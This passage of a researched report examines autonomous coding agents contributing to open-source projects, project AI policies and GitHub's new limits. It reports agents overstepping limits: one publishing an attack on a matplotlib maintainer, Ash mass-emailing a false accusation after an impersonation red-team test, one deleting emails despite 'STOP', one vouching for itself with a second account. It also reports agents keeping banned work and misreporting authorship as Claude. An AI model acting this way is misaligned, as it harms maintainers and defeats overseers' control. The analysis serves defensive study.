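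The case most like the matplotlib attack took place after those two weeks. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner and falsely told Ash that a named man was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The researcher asked Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible, and Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and others. Within minutes, other participants were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but the site had temporarily suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

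The suspension limited the damage, but nothing in the agent's instructions did. The case shows that an agent may pass on a serious accusation to everyone it can reach without checking whether it is true. It isn't evidence that agents attack people unprompted, because someone ordered this one to do it.

The impersonation worked because Ash's suspicion did not carry over between channels. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where Ash was already suspicious, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that suspicion and accepted the name. An agent could lose track of a maintainer's refusal in the same way if the maintainer explains it in one thread and the agent's next session starts from another.

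In another case, an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even after a researcher presented it as a harmless exercise. Another inspected a disguised message and refused to spread the instructions hidden in it to other agents. It also rejected more than 14 attempts to change its behavior with fake administrator commands. Two agents discussed a researcher's requests, and one persuaded the other to be more cautious.

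The case most relevant to rejected code involved an agent called Jarvis. A researcher asked it to correct a bank account number in a stored email by editing the mail server's data directly. Jarvis shared storage with the server, and the researcher argued that this access existed for exactly such corrections. Jarvis still refused to bypass the intended email interface. A contributor shows the same kind of restraint by accepting a rejection instead of looking for another way to get the change in.

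These successes are weak evidence. Two agents correctly dismissed an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one found a method that worked. None of the cases involved a rejected contribution.

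### What Copilot does when a pull request closes

Besides requiring write access, GitHub has Copilot respond only to comments that mention it, so that people can leave notes on a pull request without Copilot treating them as commands. GitHub's troubleshooting guide, *Copilot is not available in the "Assignees" list on my issue*, adds that Copilot won't respond to new comments or mentions after someone merges or closes the pull request. GitHub says this rule keeps Copilot focused on active work, but it also prevents the agent from disputing a closure on that pull request.

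Copilot can still open a second pull request, but only if a person assigns it the issue again.

Copilot also needs human approval at other points. If the person who asked for a pull request approves it, GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the number the project requires. By default, someone must approve automated workflows, such as tests, each time Copilot pushes a change. A firewall, meant mainly to prevent leaks, limits Copilot's internet access and so makes it harder for the agent to publish a complaint elsewhere.

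Copilot normally works in projects whose members have invited it. Maintainers can't assume this when an outsider's OpenClaw agent sends them code, because the outsider chooses the agent's settings.

### Do agents read the rules first?

Many projects now write instructions for agents in files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding tools can load automatically. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. The most common specific subject, covered by about half of the projects with these files, was checking work before declaring it finished. Only about a quarter of the directives came with a reason. If an agent is told that an issue is off limits but not that the issue is there to teach beginners, it may be more likely to misread the rule as prejudice, though nobody seems to have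 tested this.

Rules about AI contributions are often in separate files, such as a contributing guide, that agents rarely open. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real issues from 49 repositories that have such rules. In the 347 runs where the tool did not load the relevant rule automatically, the agents opened the right policy file 12 times (3.5%).

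Yang and colleagues then quoted the rule in AGENTS.md. In a separate condition, they let the agent finish without help, then told it which rule it had broken and gave it one chance to fix the violation. The table shows the range across the four agents.

| What the project's rule required | Complied unaided | Complied with the rule quoted | Failing runs put right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
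| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Don't contribute AI-written work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a reserved step to a person | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

The agents added missing checks and disclosures much more readily than they withdrew finished work. When they were told that the project banned AI contributions and were asked to withdraw, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew most often, in 7 of 30. In some disclosures, agents from other companies falsely signed their work as Claude.

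The agent's failure to withdraw is partly defensible, because the user had asked for a fix and the agent only prepared the pull request in a sandbox. It could reasonably have left the decision to submit to the user, but it should still have pointed out the ban. The closest comparison, 0 of 30 against 2 of 30, is far too small to support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models resist withdrawal more. The models are several months old, and each run ended before any maintainer could reply.

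These results seem to conflict with *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026), which found that agents followed the instructions in such files well. But an agent can follow instructions about how to write code without giving up its task, so it could follow nearly every line of a file and still ignore an instruction to stop.

### A stopping rule, applied to matplotlib

The rule below is an illustration. No project or vendor has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

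1. Read the issue and the project's contribution rules before writing code. If they exclude agents, don't start.
2. Disclose in the pull request that an agent wrote it, and name a person who is responsible.
3. Treat a closure as final unless the maintainer invites another attempt.
4. Reply at most once after the closure, in the same thread and only about the code or the rules.
5. Never write about the reviewer, there or anywhere else.
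6. Tell the operator about the refusal, and wait for a decision before doing related work.
7. Record the project, the issue and the stated reason, so that later sessions don't try again.

| Step | Where it would have intervened at matplotlib | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | Before any code, because the issue was for newcomers and a person had to understand the change | Yes; agents rarely opened the rules and never declined unaided |
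| Disclose | When the pull request opened, giving the maintainer someone to contact that day | Partly; prompting often helped, but the test didn't require a responsible person's name |
| Treat closure as final | At the closing comment, before the agent compared its speed-up with the maintainer's | Only indirectly; agents mostly kept banned work when asked to withdraw it |
| Reply once | After one comment on the code, with no link to an attack | No |
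| Never write about the reviewer | Before the agent researched the maintainer and published its post | No |
| Tell the operator | Before the agent posted anything further | Partly; no agent left a reserved step to a person unaided |
| Record the refusal | When the agent wrote down its lessons | No |

Reading the rules would have prevented the whole dispute, but agents are known to skip that step. The ban on writing about the reviewer would have prevented the worst of the harm even if everything before it had failed. But it would have conflicted with "Don't stand down" in the personality file, and nobody knows which instruction the model would have followed. An operator who adopts a rule like this should remove anything that contradicts it.

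Telling the operator might not have helped in this case, because the operator usually left the response to the agent. An approval step helps only if someone reads the draft and is willing to reject it.

Parts of the rule would be more reliable if the scaffold enforced them as permissions. It could stop delivering comments once a pull request closes, allow only one further reply, and send the operator a draft of any post meant for another site. It could also log the refusal, so that the record doesn't depend on the model. Two commenters on the maintainer's blog, both promoting their own agent software, argued for similar limits outside the personality file.

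### What the safeguards cost

Requiring approval slows useful work. By default, GitHub holds Copilot's workflows for approval, which protects passwords and other secrets but delays test results. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could turn the requirement off. Delays also accumulate when an agent needs approval for every reply. If its operator checks drafts every 12 hours and comments arrive at random times, each reply waits six hours on average, which adds up to a day for a pull request with four rounds of review.

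An operator could limit the delay by requiring approval only after a refusal or for posts outside the project. Projects refuse only a minority of agents' pull requests, so most contributions would proceed as before. If an agent ends all contact when its pull request is closed, a maintainer who closed it by mistake, or who asks a question afterwards, will get no answer until a person notices.

Written instructions take less work to set up, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files increased the cost of running agents by more than 20% on average without generally improving their success rate. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a small test of four coding agents, Dhuri (2026) concluded that a rules file works as advice, whereas a separate gate blocked every forbidden request that reached it.

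An agent can also ignore instructions to ask first or to stop. Willison quotes an OpenClaw user who had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails in bulk. The user typed "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" on a phone, but had to run to the computer to stop the agent.

Permissions don't depend on the model following instructions, but they work only if they block every way of taking an action. An agent that can't use its blogging tool may still be able to publish through an unrestricted command line. The agent in the July security test used a second account to vouch for itself, so a limit of one reply per account could have worked only if the operator had also prevented the agent from creating or borrowing other accounts.

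## What rules are projects setting for AI contributions?

Most projects with written rules on AI accept AI-assisted code if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, while 14.9% forbade it. Projects have written much less about what an agent or its operator should do after a contribution is rejected.

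### How common the rules are

Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Their search covered files in the repository, so it could miss projects that keep their rules only on a website. Even so, most popular projects probably have no written rule on AI.

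The rules are also very new. The team traced the history of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Projects had created 8 of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half. The table shows how the 281 policies treat different uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Communicating with maintainers | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
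| Reporting bugs and security problems | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

The earlier study *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. The rise to 83.3% is weak evidence that projects are becoming more permissive, because the earlier study sampled only the top 1,000 repositories and counted policies that discourage AI together with those that ban it.

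In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) sorted 67 projects by the reasoning behind their rules as of February 2026. They judged that 40 mainly set conditions for AI use, 14 mainly tried to keep AI-written work out, and 13 relied on the quality standards they already applied to everyone. They found many of these projects by following links from one policy to another, so the shares don't represent open source as a whole. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) links to the original policies. It first covered 32 organisations and now covers 86.

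### Bans on AI-written work

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* prohibits code and prose from language models, as well as using a model to edit, translate or find bugs. Contributors may not brainstorm with a chatbot and then share the results in their own words. People who don't write English can post in their own language and leave readers to translate.

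Several other bans are based on copyright concerns. Many projects require contributors to accept the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit their code. A model can reproduce copyrighted code from its training data without the user noticing, so the user may not be able to make that statement honestly. Yang and colleagues quote the rule at NetBSD, an operating system, which treats a language model's output as "presumed to be tainted code". Nobody may add it without written approval from the project's core team.

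QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, adopted a similar ban in 2025. The developer who submitted it, Berrangé, in *[PATCH v5 3/3] docs*, expected the legal questions to be resolved eventually and thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax". On 29 May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed relaxing the ban. His draft allows AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. He argues that projects accepting AI-assisted work have so far avoided serious legal trouble, and that QEMU could easily remove such changes if a problem emerged.

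Under the draft, individual maintainers could also approve larger AI-written changes. The limits were meant to address both workload and copyright risk, and another developer, Peter Maydell, objected that a maintainer can choose to take on extra work but shouldn't be able to accept a copyright risk for the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer may be able to tell when code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is very unlikely. Maydell also disliked allowing AI-written documentation, because no test can catch its mistakes and it may describe what the code does instead of what the code was meant to do.

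The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) has taken a middle position. Under its *AI Policy*, it declines "legally significant" contributions that contain a language model's output, except for test cases. Maintainers may accept smaller contributions if they are clearly marked. GCC plans to review the policy by the start of 2027. Alessandro, a participant in an Apache mailing list discussion, placed the AI policy of the Linux distribution Gentoo's council at the strict end of the range.

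### A person who answers for the change

More commonly, projects allow AI but require a human to take part. In Hora and colleagues' sample, 67.3% of policies required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the code. This requirement excludes most autonomous agents, even where the project hasn't mentioned them.

LLVM, the compiler project, adopted its policy after a rise in what LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions" during 2025. Contributors must read and review everything a model has written before asking anyone else to look at it. LLVM bases this on a "golden rule", under which the project has to gain more from a change than its reviewers spend on it. LLVM's term for contributions that fail this test is "extractive".

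Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide* welcomes AI-assisted work "with meaningful, task-specific human supervision" but excludes fully autonomous agents and unreviewed "AI dumps". An earlier version, preserved in a review thread by maintainer Andrew Lamb (alamb), required authors to understand and defend the core ideas, but not to understand every detail, as long as they pointed out what they were unsure of. This is a more realistic standard than full understanding, which even experienced programmers may lack when they change a large project.

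Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from commenting or opening issues or pull requests. People may use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas, but not to solve a problem they couldn't have solved themselves. The guide lists acceptable uses in more detail than it did in November 2025, when the corresponding section was headed "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage" and told people not to post a model's output as comments. Contributors may now use AI to translate or proofread a comment if they keep close to their original wording.

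Many of these rules are meant to save review time, but some are meant to keep a person accountable for the code after it is merged, when somebody may have to explain or repair it. The cloud database project CloudNativePG holds the human contributor solely responsible and does not accept "The AI generated it" as an answer. GCC allows only a human to sign the certificate of origin.

Security reports need separate rules because maintainers drop other work to investigate them. A made-up vulnerability can waste more time than a bad pull request. According to Yang and colleagues, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, tell reporters to verify a problem and describe it in their own words, and immediately ban anyone who submits a fake report. The maintainers of llama.cpp, software for running language models, require a working demonstration of the vulnerability.

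Some projects also keep easy tasks for people. Matplotlib closes AI-generated pull requests for its "good first issues". The scientific library silx has a similar rule, and its *Policy on generative AI* explains that the value of an easy task is "for a human to learn by doing".

### Disclosure and labels

In Hora and colleagues' sample, 48.8% of policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 4.6% explicitly make disclosure optional. The developers of the database ClickHouse, for example, treat AI as a normal tool, like a code editor.

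*Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation behind many cloud computing projects, emphasises accountability, licensing and reviewers' trust as reasons to require disclosure of AI use. Disclosure also helps reviewers decide how closely to examine a change. AI-assisted changes aren't necessarily worse, but reviewers can no longer assume that the contributor thought through every line.

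*AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) makes Fedora contributors responsible for the quality, licensing and usefulness of their work, whether or not they used AI. They must disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool. Brooks wrote the policy for the Linux distribution's council, and it was last reviewed in October 2025.

Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to disclose all AI use, including which tool they used and how much it did. Under its policy, anyone who can't explain their code without AI's help should not contribute. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* dates the current policy file to 22 January 2026, when it replaced a simple disclosure rule. By then, bad pull requests had increased roughly tenfold, and Ghostty's maintainers thought AI had removed the effort that used to discourage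 people from submitting them. The maintainers also began to require an accepted issue before any AI-assisted pull request.

The Linux kernel's developers ask for attribution so that they can track how AI's role is changing. By September 2026, they had dropped the requirement to name the model, partly to avoid "free advertising to proprietary software companies". No single default form of disclosure would satisfy every project. Apache Kafka accepts Claude Code's standard "Co-Authored-By" line, but RustPython requires "Assisted-by". The Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any line that credits a language model as co-author. Bonzini's draft for QEMU uses "AI-used-for", which records the kind of work rather than the product.

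### Projects closed to outside pull requests

A few projects no longer accept pull requests from outsiders. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every external pull request (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). It turns a bug fix into an issue and a proposed feature into a discussion. The maintainers can then have their own agents write the code.

The drawing library tldraw also closes outside pull requests, a policy its developers called temporary "until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". In PocketBase, a small database server, only existing collaborators can open pull requests, a restriction attributed to spam from language models. Hora and colleagues found only three policies under which projects had stopped accepting pull requests, so refusing them is still rare.

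Maintainers who have capable agents of their own gain little from a stranger's generated patch. Lars Grammel works on Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. Agents now handle much of the project's backlog. He argues that a team can come to trust an agent whose instructions it has tuned and whose past fixes it has seen. The team has no such experience with an outsider's agent, even if both agents run the same model.

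Closing the project to outside code also excludes people who write their code themselves. Fred Schott, who created Flue, wants to use the resulting discussions to learn how to bring people into the project. A thoughtful bug report can show that someone understands it, but a beginner who never gets a patch reviewed will miss much of the practice through which contributors once became maintainers.

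### Should maintainers judge the code or its author?

The case for judging only the code is that a correct patch works the same whoever wrote it. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* similarly argues that open source has thrived on the merits of each contribution, and that reviewers should treat AI-generated code no differently. Some projects apply this approach. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of command-line tools, don't want to police which tools people use, but they do want someone to be accountable.

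Shambaugh records that the matplotlib agent made much the same appeal to merit after its pull request was closed. But the foundation's guidance only partly supports that appeal. The guidance also makes contributors responsible for checking that a tool's terms are compatible with the project's licence. It is about how someone produced the code, and assumes that the contributor can make legal judgements about the code. A project can follow this advice and still refuse pull requests from unsupervised agents.

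Copyright also complicates the argument from merit. A patch may be correct because a model copied it from a source the project isn't allowed to use. Testing can't detect this, so maintainers who care about provenance need to know something about how the author worked.

People who judge the contributor as well as the patch argue that review is partly an investment in that person. Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, calls this "contributor poker" because maintainers bet on the contributor, not on the first pull request. Maintainers could often write a newcomer's change faster than they can help the newcomer finish it, but they help because a few newcomers later do much more valuable work. Most AI-based contributions to Zig had been poor, and some contributors who denied using a model turned out to be passing on its mistakes. Cro concedes that a good contributor could use a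 language model, but sees no reason to take the risk while Zig has more promising newcomers than it can help.

Whether a patch is worth reviewing can depend on whether the contributor returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch saves the project one hour of work but takes three hours to review, a net loss of two hours. If one newcomer in ten stays and eventually contributes 50 hours of work, each newcomer brings an average of five future hours, so reviewing a newcomer's patch gains the project three hours on average. If the patch comes from an agent whose operator never returns, the project loses the two hours.

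In the same example, the argument could fail if reviewing the agent's patch took only half an hour, because the patch would then be worth accepting for the code alone. It could also fail if a newcomer passes every comment to a chatbot, since they may be no more likely than the agent to become a maintainer. With these numbers, reviewing a newcomer's patch is worthwhile only if there is more than a 4% chance that they will stay.

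In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026) argues from experience at DataFusion that purely AI-generated contributions add little, because anyone on the project could have given the same issue to an agent. On one day, Saucer received three pull requests for the same problem, all apparently unedited agent output. The project lacks people to check the code, so a contributor who checks it carefully adds something that another generated patch does not. Saucer suggests that contributors show they have done this by leaving failed attempts in the commit history and writing the description by hand.

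Lamb, the DataFusion maintainer, now openly considers the author when deciding what to review. He prioritizes people who use the software, previous contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and established GitHub accounts. He acknowledges that this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record. His approach is milder than a ban, since a good patch from an unknown person may wait for weeks but can eventually get a review.

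### Testing the arguments on the matplotlib patch

The matplotlib patch gives little support to the view that projects should judge only the code. Maintainers later found the speed-up too fragile to merge from anyone, so they would also have rejected the patch purely on merit. That review would have taken longer, because somebody would have had to measure the gain on different machines.

Even if the speed-up had been reliable, the patch's value to matplotlib would have depended on who submitted it. Shambaugh had already worked out the solution, so the project could have had the faster code at any time. The purpose of the issue was to teach a person how to contribute. The argument about training is therefore the stronger one for this patch.

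The argument about responsibility also applies. Once doubts arose about the gain on other machines, a human author could have run more tests or withdrawn the claim. The agent could have run tests too, but nobody outside knew who was responsible for making sure it did. The argument would have been weaker if a named operator had checked the patch and promised to deal with any problems.

Copyright hardly matters here, because the change replaced one standard function with another as the issue described. The table shows how some other projects' rules would apply to the same patch.

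| Project | Could the project accept the code? | Could the agent submit it unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | No | No |
| GCC | Perhaps, if legally insignificant and labeled | No, a person must submit it |
| LLVM | No, because the issue was for beginners | No |
| Apache DataFusion | Yes, with human supervision | No |
| Flue | As a suggestion for the maintainers | No, Flue closes all outside pull requests |

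These projects disagree about the code but would all turn the agent away. The result could be different for a patch that fixed a serious bug that no beginner was working on. Refusing that patch because an agent sent it would leave users with the bug until a person wrote another fix, which becomes harder to defend as the bug gets more serious.

Bun, a program for running JavaScript that is written in Zig, may be an example of this drawback. Willison (2026) reports that Bun's developers made compilation four times faster in their own copy of Zig, but didn't plan to submit the change to the main project because it bans AI contributions. A Zig core contributor later explained why the project wouldn't have accepted the change anyway so, as with matplotlib, the use of AI wasn't the only obstacle.

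### What the rules require after a refusal

Neither Hora and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues counted rules on appeals or resubmission. Some policies do contain such rules, usually as part of a rule about something else.

LLVM gives its maintainers a standard reply for contributions that seem to break its policy. They can use it to ask for "additional justification for why it is valuable enough to the project" and to suggest making the change smaller or more useful. The decision belongs to the maintainers, who can ask moderators to lock the conversation if the contributor doesn't improve the change. The reply gives a person a fair chance to respond, but an agent could easily take it as an invitation to write a long defence of its code.

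Zig tries to keep disputes out of its workspaces. Its code of conduct lists "gracefully accepting constructive criticism" as good behavior, and prohibits people from discussing the code of conduct or publicly accusing someone of violating it. They can take complaints to two named members of the project. QEMU's original ban let anyone propose an exception on the mailing list. GCC has no appeal procedure, but it asks maintainers to assume good faith and guide people who haven't yet followed the policy.

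Fewer projects have rules on resubmission. Matplotlib asks first-time contributors to wait until their first pull request has been merged or closed before opening another, which limits how many they have open but doesn't prevent a second attempt at the same change. The developers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that seem fully automated and close them after three days unless a real person responds. DSPy, a library for programming language models, bars agents from opening pull requests and tells them to have their user submit the contribution instead. The user could follow that instruction by submitting the agent's code without reading it.

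Projects say much more about machine-written replies. Of the 281 policies, 78 forbid AI in communication with maintainers, often on the grounds that people should talk to people. Others set narrower limits. Palaeoverse, a collection of tools for studying fossils, accepts AI-generated code, but its *AI policy* allows AI-generated text in comments only inside a quote block. Directus, a content management tool, permits AI for drafting and translating comments.

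These rules make it hard for an agent to accept a refusal politely. Matplotlib bars agents from commenting, so even a reply such as "Understood, I won't pursue this" would break the rule. Any acknowledgement or objection has to come from the agent's operator.

Codes of conduct could cover attacks made outside a project's own spaces. Under Zig's code, someone who harasses a participant elsewhere can be blocked, and an attack on a maintainer's character in an agent's blog post would very likely count as harassment. Matplotlib may ban people or report them to GitHub if their irresponsible use of AI harms the project or its community. Both rules penalize accounts, and neither requires an operator to take down a hostile post.

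Zig bans all AI-written code, so nobody may resubmit an agent's patch, even after reviewing it. The policies of matplotlib, LLVM and GCC don't specify whether a person may take over a patch that the project refused from an agent. None of the four projects requires an operator to remove a refused task from the agent's schedule. LLVM and GCC do make a human responsible for the contribution, so a maintainer could reasonably raise these questions with that person.

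### Writing a refusal that an agent can follow

The matplotlib maintainer gave a clear reason when he closed the pull request, but he had no cause to think that he also needed to explain what the agent should do next. A refusal written for both a machine and its operator could read:

"We are declining this change because the issue is reserved for beginners, and revising the code will not alter our decision. Please do not reply or resubmit the change. The agent's operator may send one objection to the contact in our contributing guide."

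The first sentence prevents the agent from mistaking the refusal for critical review. The second covers the two actions that would make more work for the maintainer, but still lets a person point out a mistake. A project that would welcome the patch from a human should replace the first reason and state the condition, for example that a person must review the change and submit it themselves.

The llama.cpp developers go further in their contributing guide. They tell autonomous agents to stop and "UPDATE your memory or configuration to EXCLUDE llama.cpp" from their targets. This is a sensible way to prevent repeat attempts in later sessions. However, a carefully designed agent should be wary of strangers who tell it to change its own settings, because attackers give similar instructions. Such an agent can more easily respect a plain statement of the project's decision, and its operator can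 update its memory.

Nobody appears to have tested whether wording like this reduces arguments or repeat submissions. Agents that learned of a ban after finishing their work mostly kept the work, so clearer wording may not be enough to change the model's behavior. It would still help an operator who reads it, and a maintainer could reuse it as a standard reply instead of writing an explanation each time.

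## How are the rules enforced, and do they work?

Maintainers enforce most AI rules by manually closing the pull requests that break them. In 2026 GitHub added controls that block some pull requests before anyone has to read them, but there is little evidence so far that these reduce maintainers' work. The maintainers of Apache DataFusion limited each outsider to three open pull requests at a time, but their queue was still growing in December.

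### GitHub's new controls

Maintainers could previously restrict outsiders' activity on a public project only temporarily. In February, GitHub added the first permanent settings. Maintainers can now turn pull requests off, which also hides existing ones, or restrict them to collaborators, meaning people with write access (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub added a milder option that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each outsider may have open in a project at once and put trusted people on a bypass list (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026).

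Later that month, GitHub announced a similar setting for issues in *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that automatic exemptions for established accounts followed on 28 October.

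| Control | Added in 2026 | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn pull requests off | February | Open an issue, if the project allows it |
| Reserve pull requests for collaborators | February | Comment on existing pull requests |
| Limit open pull requests | June | Open pull requests up to the limit, and any number of drafts |
| Reserve issues for collaborators | June | Open a pull request, if the project allows it |
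| Exempt established accounts from the limit | October | Exceed the limit with an old enough account or enough merged pull requests in the project |

Exempting users from a limit on open pull requests carries a risk. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) told the other maintainers of the mapping software GRASS that he had left the bypass list empty so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

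Maintainers can stop an argument over a pull request they have already rejected by locking the thread or using a newer feature, archiving. None of the controls in the table does this. According to the newsletter Main Branch, archiving a pull request closes it, locks it and hides it from everyone except the project's administrators. This ends the exchange on that page, but researchers can no longer read the agent's replies, and an operator who missed the closing comment can no longer read why the pull request was rejected.

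### Why a limit doesn't shorten the queue by itself

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* contains testimonials from three projects but no measurements from before and after a project adopted a limit. A maintainer of AutoGPT says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Another testimonial comes from OpenClaw, which received so many pull requests that it built its own bots to fight spam. GitHub chose these quotes to promote the feature, so they show little beyond the fact that some maintainers like it.

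The limit applies to how many pull requests an account has open at once, so the faster maintainers reject them, the sooner the account can submit more. If a project allows three and closes each bad one after six hours, which was roughly the median for the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, one account could submit up to 12 a day.

The total also depends on the number of accounts. If 200 outsiders each have three pull requests open, the project has 600 to review, even though nobody has broken the rule. GitHub acknowledges that a limit in one project does not stop an account from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring controls for that.

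### What happened at Apache DataFusion

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. On 3 September, one account opened 12 in under three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests.

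Lamb can't see how the contributors worked, but he infers from the speed that most of the new pull requests probably came from short prompts, with little or no human review. He thinks most of the contributors meant well and had simply given an agent an instruction such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects".

The maintainers made several changes, and Lamb's post gives very different amounts of evidence about their effects.

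| Change | What Lamb reports afterwards |
|---|---|
| Limit people without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts | The total was still climbing on 1 December |
| Ask agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and close unsupervised ones sooner | No figures |
| Identify prolific authors with a script, and close their pull requests if they ignore comments or paste in unedited agent replies | No figures |
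| Run automated tests in contributors' own forks | Test runs took minutes again, after days when jobs waited more than seven hours to start |
| Request changes more often, even on approved pull requests | Examples of shorter, clearer code |

Moving the tests to contributors' own GitHub allowances is the only change with a clear measured benefit. The large number of pull requests had used up the computing capacity that the Apache Software Foundation provides for its projects' tests. The change works equally well against people and agents, because maintainers don't have to decide who wrote the code. It saves computer time, but a person still has to read the result.

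Requesting changes improved some of the code. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. Another went from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the generated comments and rewrite them in their own words. He also stopped a series of patches that each handled one special case and introduced new bugs, and the project is now working on a proper design. These improvements took several rounds of review, so they don't show that requesting changes reduced the work.

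The queue might have grown even faster without the limit, so its growth doesn't prove that the limit failed. GitHub could check this because it knows when each project turned on its limit and how many pull requests arrived before and after. It could compare those projects with similar ones that adopted a limit later. Even then, the number of open pull requests would be an imperfect measure, because a maintainer can reduce it by closing good work unread.

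### Taking away the reward

In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying bounties for reports of security vulnerabilities, to remove the incentive to submit false ones. Chiang recounts that the bounty programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities since April 2019 and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were, so maintainers had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability.

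These figures explain the decision to end the bounty, but they can't show whether it worked because they all come from before the bounty ended. Honest researchers also lose their payment. Removing the reward could reduce automated reports, since an agent's operator may be running it to earn money.

Stenberg left pull requests open because nobody at curl needs to review one until it has passed about 200 automated tests. A security report is mostly a written argument, which a project can't test in the same way.

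### Letting agents do the sorting

Some maintainers now use their own agents to deal with the backlog. By late June, Vercel's AI SDK had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. The company set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Four weeks later, according to Vercel's own figures, reported by MacManus, this system wrote 25–35% of the project's merged pull requests and closed 70–80% of issues. The share of closed issues doesn't show how many the agents solved correctly.

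The team behind Astro, a tool for building websites, uses agents in a similar way, but also asks the person who reported a bug to try the agent's fix before a maintainer looks at it. This is sensible because that person can usually tell whether the problem is gone. Fred Schott, Astro's creator, says the team has caught up after five years of issues arriving faster than it could handle them.

Lamb is more cautious. He has seen maintainers approve pull requests apparently just because a coding agent had approved them, and he thinks this has made the code worse. He still sees generated code that works but solves a problem nobody has. An agent that checks only whether a fix matches its description would approve that code.

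### Vouching for strangers

Under a vouching scheme, newcomers need a trusted person's approval before they can take part. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes one called Vouch, by Ghostty creator Mitchell Hashimoto. Only trusted maintainers can vouch for someone, so the agent in the July security test could not have got in by using its second account to recommend the first.

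But an account can become untrustworthy after someone vouches for it. Chiang points to the backdoor in the compression tool xz and to the Shai-Hulud worm, where attackers published malicious releases from accounts that projects already trusted. He argues that restrictions on outsiders reduce the volume of bad contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. Self-running agents make that problem harder, because an operator can replace the model or rewrite the personality file while keeping the same account and its good record.

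### Can maintainers recognise AI-written code?

Maintainers often try to distinguish AI-written contributions from human ones, but no published study appears to have tested how accurately they do it. For some of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, the only reason maintainers gave was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave that reason for 54. Some of the contributors who protested denied using AI, but nobody checked who was right.

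Even a maintainer who is good at recognising unreviewed agent output would wrongly accuse some contributors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pull requests are unreviewed agent output, and a maintainer recognises 80% of them but wrongly suspects 5% of the rest. The maintainer would catch 240 and wrongly suspect 35 others. To measure the real error rates, researchers could show maintainers patches whose origins they had recorded in advance, including some that a person had written with AI help.

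Some bots ask for evidence. One tells authors to include a screenshot if they are human and have tested the change. An agent could produce a screenshot too, but evidence that the change works is useful whoever wrote it. Another bot tells authors to resubmit if they believe it closed their pull request by mistake, which an agent could easily take as permission to try again.

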